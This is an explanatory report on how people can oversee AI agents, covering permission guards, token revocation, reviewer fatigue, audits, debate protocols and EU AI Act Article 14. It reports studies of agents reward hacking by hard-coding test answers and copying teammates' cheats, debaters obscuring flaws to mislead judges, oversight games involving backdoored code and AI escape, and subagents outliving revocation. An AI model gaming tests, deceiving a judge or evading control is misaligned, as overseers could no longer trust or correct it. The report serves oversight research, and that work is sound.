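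The researchers then built a predictor that combined two methods. A language model used a person's past answers, age, education, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. It also took into account the more confident suggestions from a recommendation system, which found people with similar answers.

The predictor matched people's decisions 85.1% of the time. It granted 15.2% of the requests the person would have refused and refused 14.8% of those the person would have allowed. With no past answers from the person, accuracy fell to 66.9%, slightly below the 69% it would have reached by granting every request. Answers about one to four earlier tasks raised accuracy to 77.7%.

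Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the predictor decided only the cases where it was confident, but those made up just 25.9% of requests. Of 1,000 requests, it would decide 259, get about 15 of them wrong and still prompt the user for the other 741. If it decided all 1,000, it would get about 149 wrong, including 47 where it shared data against the user's wishes.

Even these figures are probably optimistic, because the test included only answers where people said "always" or "never". When a task needed the data, people asked to be consulted again more than half the time. The predictor was also weak on some of the most sensitive data. It got only 59% of decisions about payment details right, mostly because it refused to share them when the person would have agreed, so it might well have blocked Dana's flight.

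A perfect predictor of people's data-sharing decisions would still copy their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed certain data, they shared it 78% of the time. Wu and colleagues measured agreement with the user. That is a reasonable goal for matters of taste, such as whether to share a music history, but a poor substitute for checking whether a tool needs a passport number.

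### Whether automated guards follow written permission

Sometimes the permission exists in writing, and the guard only has to apply it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this in 50 scenarios, each with one action and four sets of documents. Two sets permitted the action and two didn't. For example, a $75 refund is allowed if the employee has an active grant for refunds of up to $100, but not if the grant has been revoked. A guard that always allows or always blocks the action gets half of the cases wrong.

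Two of the eight guards tested, the open models Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, decided all 160 test cases correctly. The other six each allowed between 6 and 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. The worst was a content-safety filter, included to test whether the ability to recognize harmful text would carry over to recognizing missing permission, which it did not. On the 28 cases about revoked or replaced grants, the six scored between 25% and 93%. The 160 cases come from only 40 scenarios, so the two perfect scores don't show that those models would never miss a revoked grant.

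A guard can also look safe because a malfunction makes it block most actions. When Jing and colleagues asked a smaller Qwen model to give detailed reasons in a fixed format, it allowed no forbidden actions but only 10 of the 80 permitted ones. The software usually couldn't read the model's badly formatted answers, and it blocked the action whenever that happened. When the model was forced to use the right format, it allowed 71 of the permitted actions and still no forbidden ones.

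The researchers then gave three models 1,215 requests governed by formal access rules. Qwen3.5-27B got 99.1% right, with one wrong approval and ten wrong refusals. Also requiring Safeguard's approval prevented the wrong approval but blocked another 171 legitimate requests. If the agents' users responded by granting broader permissions, the second check could easily do more harm than good.

For this part of the test, the correct answers came from OpenFGA and Cedar, conventional programs that calculate who may do what. Where an organization can write its permissions as formal rules, it should let such a program apply them and use the model only for permissions that exist only in prose. South and colleagues suggest a similar division. A model would turn an instruction such as "read the project files but not the financial folders" into formal rules, the user would correct and approve them once,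 and ordinary software would enforce them. They left testing the translation to later work.

### Stopping an agent that holds a token

Suppose someone decides to stop an agent that makes 10 calls a minute with a five-minute token. If the agent renewed its token just before the decision, and services check only the expiry time, it can make 50 more calls. If the decision comes at a random moment, the average is 25. Each subagent with its own token can add another 50:

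most calls after the decision = number of tokens × calls per minute × lifetime in minutes

| Token lifetime | One agent | With four subagents | Renewals per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 600 calls | 3,000 calls | 24 |
| 5 minutes | 50 calls | 250 calls | 288 |
| 1 minute | 10 calls | 50 calls | 1,440 |

These limits hold only if the issuer refuses all renewals from the moment of the decision and no token outlives its parent. If a token could outlive its parent, the agent could sign a new five-minute token for a subagent seconds before its own expired, and the subagent could carry on for nearly ten minutes after the decision.

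The count also leaves out calls made before the decision to revoke. If nobody notices a problem for an hour, the five agents will have made 3,000 calls by then. Cutting the token lifetime from five minutes to one would prevent at most 200 of the 3,250 total. Once lifetimes are down to a few minutes, shortening them further helps much less than noticing problems sooner, unless a program makes the decision.

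A token can expire without the service receiving a message, which is why the web came to rely on expiry. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) lists five-minute tokens as one way to make revocation easier, and warns that revoking a token is extremely hard or impossible if services check it entirely offline.

With a central status check, the service checks the token with the issuer before each call, so revocation takes effect at the next call. The five agents above would generate 50 checks a minute, which is a trivial load. It is harder to decide what the service should do when the issuer doesn't respond. Browsers mostly proceeded without an answer, but a service can more easily refuse an agent, since a flight booking can usually wait a few minutes. Reusing each answer for five minutes saves time, but revocation can then again take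 up to five minutes to take effect.

Withdrawing the parent grant stops a whole group of agents at once. When Dana revokes the assistant's token, any service that checks the full chain also rejects the subagents' tokens. Each link requires an extra check, so longer chains take longer to verify. *xChk* (2026) describes a system that instead finds all of a parent agent's descendants when someone deletes the parent, then revokes them and their keys. Another method gives each subagent a credential that expires without regular proof that its parent is still running. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) credits this method with limiting the "zombie window" in which subagents outlive their parent, the failure that Reid and colleagues warned about.

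Revoking authority gets harder when a subagent works for several parents. If Dana and a colleague both use the same flight subagent, revoking the subagent's own credential would also stop the colleague's booking. *VERA* (2026) points out that certificate-style revocation applies to credentials and proposes revoking individual links between agents instead. Revoking Dana's link would then leave her colleague's valid.

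A sensible arrangement would use all three methods: short lifetimes by default, withdrawal of the parent grant to end a task, and a status check before anything hard to undo, such as a payment. Even then, work that a service has already accepted may go ahead. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that has queued a message and made a reservation. The controller cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process end, but the message is still in the queue, and another program can use it to turn the reservation into a purchase.

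The proposed remedy is a barrier at the service that carries out the final action, so that the service rejects work under the withdrawn grant even if it accepted that work earlier. In a small test with simulated services, scheduled actions still went through in all three runs without the barrier and in none of the four runs with it. The system also reports "indeterminate" when it can't establish whether everything has stopped, instead of treating a lack of response as success. It can't establish this for any service that offers no way to check or block pending work.

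### Where the standards stand

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, has added several protections that agents can use. Besides Rich Authorization Requests, Sharma and colleagues mention DPoP, which ties a token to a secret key so that a thief can't use the token without the key. The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, the basis of South and colleagues' design. Flanagan's October overview, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026), lists the foundation among many bodies working on different parts of AI standards. New groups appear almost weekly, but she found less direct duplication between the IETF and the web standards body W3C than one might expect.

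In the United States, NIST is still gathering views on agent identity. Its February draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which also mentions a planned demonstration project. NCCoE, the NIST center running the project, has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST followed with a series of blog posts. The second, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), appeared on October 27.

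In September, NIST (2026) published final general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. A company that deploys agents today can therefore rely on established standards for individual tokens, but it mostly has to choose among recent proposals for a chain that runs from a user through several agents.

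### Authorized but not intended

Dana's booking would pass every check even if the subagent bought a $449 ticket with two stops when a direct flight cost $300. A misleading web page or poor judgment could cause that. The chain proves that Dana authorized the purchase of one flight on March 14 for up to $450, but not that she wanted this particular flight.

The fewer actions a valid chain allows, the more it reveals about what the user intended. A mandate to send Bob $100 once allows a single action, so a request that passes is almost certainly what the user meant, whereas a mandate to manage someone's travel allows thousands. Bucci and colleagues describe an agent that needs to move money to pay bills on time. The same permission would let it put the money into a risky investment.

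PAuth can limit an agent's authority only as precisely as the user states the task. Sharma and colleagues note that a $500 spending cap doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user said $100, and their system would catch that. But they assume that the task is unambiguous and treat vague instructions as a separate problem. No service can derive one exact expected call from an instruction like "find me a good flight".

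Tired users also tend to grant broad mandates. In what Bucci and colleagues call "authority creep", a cautious user starts an agent with few permissions, approves nearly every request for more, stops reading the requests, and finally grants wide authority to end the interruptions. Many Claude Code users have done much the same with broad allow rules. A growing number of requests therefore pushes people towards broad mandates, under which a valid chain is the weakest evidence of what they wanted.

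## How little human judgment could suffice: attention budgets, sampling and debate

A broad mandate lets an agent do thousands of things its user never considered, so somebody may still have to judge what it does. If no one can judge every action, an organization can send only the riskiest ones to a person, check a random sample afterwards, or have AI systems argue about an action until one small point is left for a person to decide. Researchers have worked out how much human judgment each method would need, and the answers depend heavily on whether a single bad action can do lasting harm.

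### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets worse as requests accumulate. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* reviews. After that they lose two percentage points of reliability with each review, until they catch only one dangerous action in five. At the *n*th review:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

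Suppose agents take 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the only reviewer can check 25. A guard, a program that scores each action for risk, sends the most suspicious actions to the reviewer and lets the rest run. The numbers in the second column are invented, but a reasonably good guard would rank most of the dangerous actions near the top. The example assumes that the dangerous actions are spread evenly through each batch.

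| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions among them | Average reliability | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | 100% | 7 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 87% | 7.4 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 56% | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 24% | 2.4 |

A reviewer who sees every action catches about a third as many dangerous ones as a reviewer who sees only 25. The best batch is somewhat larger than the reviewer's capacity, because the first few extra reviews reduce reliability only slightly and include more of the dangerous actions.

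The order of the reviews matters too. If the reviewer went through all 1,000 actions but started with the 25 most suspicious, then the next 75, then the rest, they would catch about 8.1 of the ten. In this model, a harmless request makes the reviewer more likely to miss a dangerous one only if the harmless one is reviewed first. An organization can sort past records this way but not live requests, because an agent that asks at nine in the morning needs an answer before the afternoon's requests arrive.

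An attacker could tire the reviewer on purpose. In Turan's simulation, when a guard sends the reviewer 88% of routine actions, the reviewer approves a malicious request hidden behind 50 harmless actions 40% of the time. A guard that sends only 26% doesn't tire the reviewer until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. With 250, the attack succeeds about 80% of the time against either guard.

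Turan assumed the shape of the curve without measuring it. The nearest measurement, Anthropic's study of testers, supports the decline but not the assumption that reviewers start out perfect. If a fresh reviewer caught only 17% of dangerous actions, as the testers did early in a session, they would catch about one in the batch of 25 instead of seven.

Turan also ran the model on 125 real examples of coding agents' actions, such as installing a package or reading a password file. With a capacity of 25, the least danger got through when the guard sent up 64% of the actions. That still let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when the guard sent up everything. The 64% figure won't apply to ordinary work, because two thirds of these examples counted as dangerous.

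Those labels are also open to dispute. One person wrote them, and when Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles (cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance), agreement between the roles was only 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Some of what the model counts as missed danger therefore reflects differences in how much risk people will accept.

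### When to hand a decision to a person

Turan credits the main ideas to earlier research on deferral, which asks when a program should pass a decision to a human expert. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trace it back to 1970, when C. K. Chow proposed that a program should pass on the cases it is unsure about. In 2018, David Madras and colleagues objected that this ignores whether the expert would do any better. The usual rule since then is to defer a case only if:

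chance that the expert is right > chance that the program is right

If a program is 80% likely to be right about a request, it should defer to a fresh reviewer who is 95% likely to be right, but not to the same reviewer after a long day, when they are only 60% likely to be right.

Taken literally, this rule would send every case to the best expert. Alves and colleagues therefore limit each expert's workload. They also assign different costs to different errors, since a missed fraud usually costs more than a false alarm. In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts, their method lowered the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) adds a simulated expert who warms up, then tires, and starts fresh the next day. A program that tracked the expert's workload made better use of the expert than programs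 that assumed constant accuracy. All three studies simulated the people, so they show how to allocate attention once someone knows how it declines, but that decline still needs to be measured.

None of this makes the budget grow with volume. If the 1,000 actions become 100,000 and the ten dangerous ones become 1,000, a fresh reviewer can still look at only 25. Even a perfect guard would leave 975 dangerous actions to a program or a tired reviewer.

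### Checking a random sample

An audit checks actions after they have run, so no agent has to wait and the auditor can take as long as each case needs. If the auditor checks a random share *q* of all actions, each fault has a chance of 1 − *q* of escaping. With *k* faults, and an auditor who recognizes every fault they look at:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If an auditor checks a random 1% of an agent's actions, the chance of catching at least one fault is 1% when there is one fault, 10% when there are ten, 63% when there are 100 and 95% when there are 300. An agent that keeps making the same mistake will make it about 100 times, on average, before the auditor sees it.

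Auditing a random 1% of actions may be acceptable for reversible mistakes. Suppose an agent files 300 invoices under the wrong tax code. The audit will very probably catch at least one, and the company can then search for the same pattern, find the rest and correct them all. But if an agent deletes a customer database once, the audit has a 99% chance of missing the deletion and a 1% chance of finding it after the data are gone. Auditing half of all actions would make detection more likely but wouldn't recover the data.

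For a given fault rate, the number of checks an audit needs barely grows with the number of actions. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault, an auditor needs about 3 ÷ *p* checks, where *p* is the share of actions that are faulty. If 1% are faulty, 300 checks are enough, whether the agents took ten thousand actions or ten million. But rare faults need far more checks. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier example of a million requests a day, the auditor needs about 30,000 checks, or 375 hours at 45 seconds each. Even if 300 checks find nothing, the fault rate could still be nearly 1%, which in that example would mean almost 10,000 faults a day.

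Auditors also miss faults. If an auditor recognizes only a share *h* of the faults they look at, *q* in the formula becomes *q* × *h*. If *h* is 60%, there must be about 500 faults, instead of 300, for a 1% audit to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

People could sensibly approve irreversible actions beforehand and audit a sample of the rest. If about ten of the 1,200 requests that the 100 agents raise each hour are irreversible, as Anthropic's estimate suggests, and an auditor checks 1% of the others, that makes about 22 reviews an hour, with more than two and a half minutes for each. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews would still start to tire early in the second hour, though Turan's model doesn't quantify how much a slower pace would help.

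### Faults that spread

The audit formula holds even when faults share a cause, as long as the auditor picks actions at random. But it takes the number of faults as given. People who rely on audits usually also assume that faults arise independently, so that last month's rate is a fair guide to this month's, and that finding a fault ends it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives good reason to doubt both assumptions. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid set programming problems that included a faulty test. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the answer the test required. The instructions forbade this, and an honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone and 94% cheated when a shared record showed them a teammate's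 cheat marked as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents gave no warning, the number of cheats among the other 191 agents rose from about 21 (11%) in the first round to about 57 (30%) three rounds later. A 1% audit would have a 19% chance of finding at least one of those cheats in the first round and a 44% chance in the last, so faults that spread are easier to find but leave more to repair by the time they are found.

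An auditor who only marks a bad action as rejected may leave other agents with a working example to copy. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

Restarting the agents looks more promising. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. Warnings from honest agents also helped. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second. But when the record already contained an accepted cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning.

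How far cheating spreads depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the networks, no agent cheated on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the agents had a stronger temptation to cheat than most work offers because honest code could never pass the faulty test. Still, an organization that runs many copies of one model on shared files shouldn't assume that the copies' faults are independent.

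### Debate

More time won't help a reviewer who can't tell whether an action is right. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems, each trained to win, argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They claim it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and the judge has to follow only the one line of argument the debaters still dispute.

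One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, states how many primes are below a million. Checking her count directly means testing a million numbers. In a debate, Alice also states how many primes are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until a single number is left, which takes about 20 rounds. The judge checks that Alice's counts add up in each round and tests the final number. A range of a billion would take only ten more rounds.

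In theory, a judge who can make only quick checks can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since it assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power. In their one small experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

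### Why the judge's work need not grow

An honest debater with ordinary computing power might lose under the 2018 rules, because winning could require an impossibly long computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest side can win with a reasonable amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited power. In their simplest version:

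1. Alice does the whole task and writes down every step, including how she expects people to answer each question that calls for human judgment.
2. Bob searches her steps for a mistake and either accepts them all or names one that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone. If it is wrong, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice does.

One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes her prediction, people read that one study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

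The theorem limits the number of human judgments that a debate needs. If people always answer a question the same way, that number is the same for a task of a thousand steps as for one of a billion. Alice, who writes the steps, and Bob, who searches them, do the extra work. The only thing that gets longer for the judge is the location of the disputed step, which grows by one binary digit each time the task doubles in length.

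This depends on several assumptions. A person with enough time must be able to judge the full written argument, which rules out reasoning that no human could follow. The debaters must predict human judgments accurately. One of them must also play the honest strategy, because if Alice and Bob both want a bad action to go ahead, Bob will accept it.

People don't always give the same answer, so a second version of the theorem allows for random variation. It requires that if the probability of each answer shifts by at most some amount, the probability of the final result shifts by less than *K* times that amount. The number of human judgments then grows with *K*², but still not with the length of the task. If the result is sensitive to many separate judgments, *K* can be as large as the number of steps, and the saving in human judgments disappears.

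A constant number of human judgments can still be very large. Taken literally with *K* = 1, the published procedure has people judge the disputed step about 20 million times to estimate very precisely how often they agree. A tighter analysis could probably greatly reduce that number, but the theorem alone doesn't show that the amount of human work is practical.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of the debate and the original question a judge has to read. If a circuit of *s* basic logical operations can compute the answer, the judge needs at most:

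log₂(*s*) + 3

The paper puts the figure at around 20 for an input of a million bits. This result is for debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper lists debates between real language models as still to be tested.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

A dishonest debater can break an easy question into pieces so hard that an honest opponent can't find the false one, even if both know there is one. Debaters used this tactic without prompting in earlier experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the opponent's job. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into smaller ones, and the other, Bob, only estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to pick an estimate she says is wrong, and they examine that one further. If she has hidden the flaw so well that she can't find it either, she can't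 show that Bob's low estimates are mistaken, and she loses.

The paper illustrates debate with a large pull request. One model writes the code and another criticizes it, and their dispute narrows to which version of a library the live system uses. A person can look that up without reading the rest of the code, whereas curl's maintainers have to understand each finding themselves.

Bob's new job means that the procedure rejects some correct arguments. If tiny shifts in the estimates would change an argument's conclusion, the argument loses even when the conclusion is true, because the procedure can't distinguish it from a false argument. For an agent, that would mean more false alarms. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by how the first version defined this sensitivity.

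### Doing without an honest debater

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that either debater will reliably be truthful, or that the two will be equally capable. They show that a judge can check a single AI system if the result is robust, meaning that it would stay the same even if a small share *ε* of the human answers behind it were wrong. A false result must then rest on more than that share of wrong answers, so the judge can find one by sampling. For *m* random checks:

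chance of missing every wrong answer < (1 − *ε*)ᵐ

With *ε* at 1%, 300 random checks have less than a 5% chance of finding no fault. Audits use the same arithmetic, but here robustness guarantees that a false result has many faults.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the judge's work in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. After each question, the judge restores the AI system to an earlier saved state, so the system can't adjust its answers to fit earlier questions. In their largest test, about 76 checks replaced 67 million, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. By the formula above, 76 checks can give that much certainty only if the result would still hold with roughly 30% of the answers wrong, which is a very high tolerance for error. They also used a digit-recognition program in place of human judgment.

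An agent's work is seldom robust in this sense. As Chen and colleagues explain, if a result hinges on every answer, the judge has to check them all. If one action in a million deletes a database, the other actions don't make up for the loss. The rewinding method also fails if the AI system can keep notes somewhere that the judge doesn't restore, and an agent with access to files or email has many such places.

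### How well weaker judges do

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives debate some experimental support. Human judges became more accurate after a debate, while AI judges weaker than the debaters did not. Groups of people who discussed the debate did not do significantly better with AI judges added than without them. These results suggest that we can't save human time simply by replacing the human judge with a weaker, cheaper model.

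Much of debate's benefit seems to come from evidence that the judge would otherwise not see. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate has done better than advice from a single model when the debaters could quote from a passage hidden from the judge, but the gains in mathematics, coding and logic were smaller. Many approval prompts also leave out evidence. If a prompt shows only `python3 setup.py`, a second model could quote the line in the script that deletes the user's files.

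More rounds of argument can also partly make up for a weak judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models on the verdicts of a deliberately weakened AI judge. When the first debater could reply to the second, the trained models were nearly as accurate as those trained with the normal judge and no reply.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen model grows. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop or expose an opponent, and related each model's results to its general ability, expressed as an Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess. A 400-point gap means that the stronger player should win about ten games out of eleven. From the fitted trends, they estimated how often a guard would succeed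 against an opponent rated 400 points higher.

| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behavior hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge guessing at random would score 50%. Success rates generally fall further as the gap widens. More encouragingly, judges were more accurate when they were stronger, while stronger debaters were no better at persuading them, so a better overseer does help in this game.

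The estimates already assume that the guard may work in stages. A trusted model first checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one, and every stage has to succeed. Using several stages helps in games that favor the guard, but a single stage tends to be best in games that favor the opponent. The games are simple, and their players were models from 2025 or earlier acting out a role, so the percentages are a rough guide at most to overseeing today's agents.

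Engels and colleagues also work out how repeated risk adds up. If each trial of oversight fails with probability *p*, trials are independent, and one failure means a permanent loss of control, then:

trials until failure is as likely as not = ln(½) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

At one failure in 10,000 trials, that comes to about 6,900 trials, which takes nearly two years at ten trials a day but only a week at 1,000 a day. Most agent failures are far less serious than a permanent loss of control, but the same arithmetic applies to any irreversible harm.

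### One debate for every action

The debate theorems limit the human work in a single debate, but not the number of debates. Irving and colleagues note that a system acting in the world needs one debate per action, because each action depends on what happened after the previous one. If every debate ended in one 45-second judgment, a million actions a day would take 12,500 hours of judging.

The 2018 and 2023 papers both avoid this burden by using people mainly in training. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the judge's verdicts, so that people decide only some of the debates. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 procedure, no person takes part after training, and the system accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. Bob is then an automated reviewer like those in Codex and Claude Code, and the number of dangerous actions he misses grows with volume, as theirs does.

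People who approve agents' actions today rarely hear an argument against approving. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in what researchers call consultancy, where a single model argues for its answer and responds to questions. In experiments where the model had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate, often because the model obscured the evidence. A user who approves an action from the agent's own description, without asking questions, has even less information than a judge in consultancy.

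A single debate about a whole day's log would use less human time. Alice would claim that every action was acceptable, and Bob would name the one he thought was worst. If Alice was right, one judgment would be enough, however many actions the log contained. Finding all 100 dangerous actions in a log of a million would take at least 100 judgments, so the human work would grow with the number of faults and Bob's false accusations rather than the number of actions. This goes beyond what the theorems prove about agents, and it relies on Bob being able and willing to find the faults. Like an audit, it would also come too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

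## What the law and the critics require of a human overseer

A person who audits a random sample, or judges a single debate about a day's log, reviews only a handful of an agent's actions. Whether that is lawful depends on what the agent does. The main binding rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Its duties don't apply yet, so companies are preparing without court rulings to guide them.

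### Which agents the law covers, and when

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, assessing credit and controlling safety components in transport or surgery. Article 14 would therefore require human oversight of an agent that screens job applicants, but generally not of one that fixes failing tests for an online shop. This leaves most approval prompts in Claude Code and Codex to the companies and their users.

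The Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act's existing definitions cover agents, although it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) are less confident in *Regulating AI Agents*. They note that the EU adopted the Act before agents were widely used, and they see significant obstacles to governing agents with it.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, 2026 and delays them. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products.

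There is still little official guidance on oversight. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, report that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems count as high-risk, and that guidance on the duties will come later. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has a guide specifically on Article 14, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

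European standards bodies are also drafting a standard on human oversight. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published the draft as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took public comments until October 7. If the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

### What the overseer must be able to do

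The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but the text sets no maximum number of requests per reviewer, minimum review time or acceptable miss rate. The provider, which develops the system, can build the safeguards in, specify safeguards for the deployer (the organization using the system) to carry out, or do both.

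The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output and monitor it for anomalies. Monitoring becomes harder as the number of actions grows, unless software picks out what the person should look at, but understanding the system does not, since someone who has learned that an agent confuses similar file names doesn't have to relearn it for each action.

The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is a weak requirement, because awareness may not change behavior. A third of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues knew they had become less careful with permission prompts, and evidently that hadn't made them careful again. The draft standard also covers testing for automation bias, which could reveal more than a training course that warns people about it.

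Article 14 also requires that the overseer can decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The overseer needs time as well as authority to do this. A recruiter can overrule a recommended rejection before the letter goes out, but nobody can stop a deletion that finishes in under a second unless the agent waits for approval.

Finally, the overseer must be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. One press can stop a thousand actions, so a stop button works even at high volume, provided that someone notices the problem. Reaching a safe state may be harder, because an agent stopped halfway through a transfer may have taken money from one account without paying it into the other. When agents from several organizations work together, as Reid and colleagues explain, no organization controls the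 whole system, so no single stop button reaches every agent.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise, according to the German engineering association VDE.

Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act waives this check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Large numbers of matches seem especially likely in those areas.

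The human work here grows in proportion to the number of matches. If a system produces 1,000 matches a day that someone wants to act on, and two reviewers each spend two minutes on every match, the checks take about 67 hours of work a day. Two checks can catch many more false matches than one. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 9%. Their errors probably won't be independent if both see the same confident suggestion from the system. The draft standard includes provisions on keeping reviewers independent and on technically preventing anyone from using unreviewed matches.

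### Whether limits and samples are enough

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action of an ordinary high-risk system. The two-person rule suggests that lawmakers explicitly required individual confirmation where they wanted it. But it is open to interpretation whether someone who sets an agent's limits and reads a sample of its work provides effective oversight.

Suppose an agent screens 10,000 job applications and wrongly rejects 200 of them. A recruiter who reads a random 1% of its decisions and recognizes every mistake has an 87% chance of finding at least one of the 200. If the rejection letters go out two days after the decisions, the recruiter can look for the same error in other decisions and reverse it before then. If the letters go out at once and the recruiter reads the sample a month later, applicants may already have lost the job to someone else.

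The first arrangement plausibly satisfies Article 14, especially if the recruiter can also stop the agent and software flags unusual decisions. The second probably doesn't, because the recruiter has no practical way to intervene while the system is in use. Even in the first, the recruiter could have overruled any of the 10,000 decisions but saw a reason to look at only 100, and a court might not consider that effective oversight.

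The draft standard gives some support to oversight by sampling. It has separate provisions for reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening when an alert sounds and monitoring continuously, as well as for overload and for cases where people can't intervene in real time. Its drafters evidently don't expect one person to approve everything, though a draft doesn't settle the law. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch issue from the EU's data protection supervisor, also includes auditing and sampling among practical approaches, but it expressly offers no legal interpretation. It still describes real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because the overseer can still prevent the harm.

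A company may also have to prove that its overseer could have intervened. Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, observes that many organizations can show that someone overrode an AI system, but far fewer can show what that person saw at the time. Royce Priem, replying to Phiri, reads the override and stop clauses as assuming a period in which a person can still act. Priem argues that whether that period was open must be recorded when the decision is made, because nobody can reconstruct it later. The wording of Article 14 does not require such a record, but it would be useful evidence in a dispute.

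### Singapore's checkpoints

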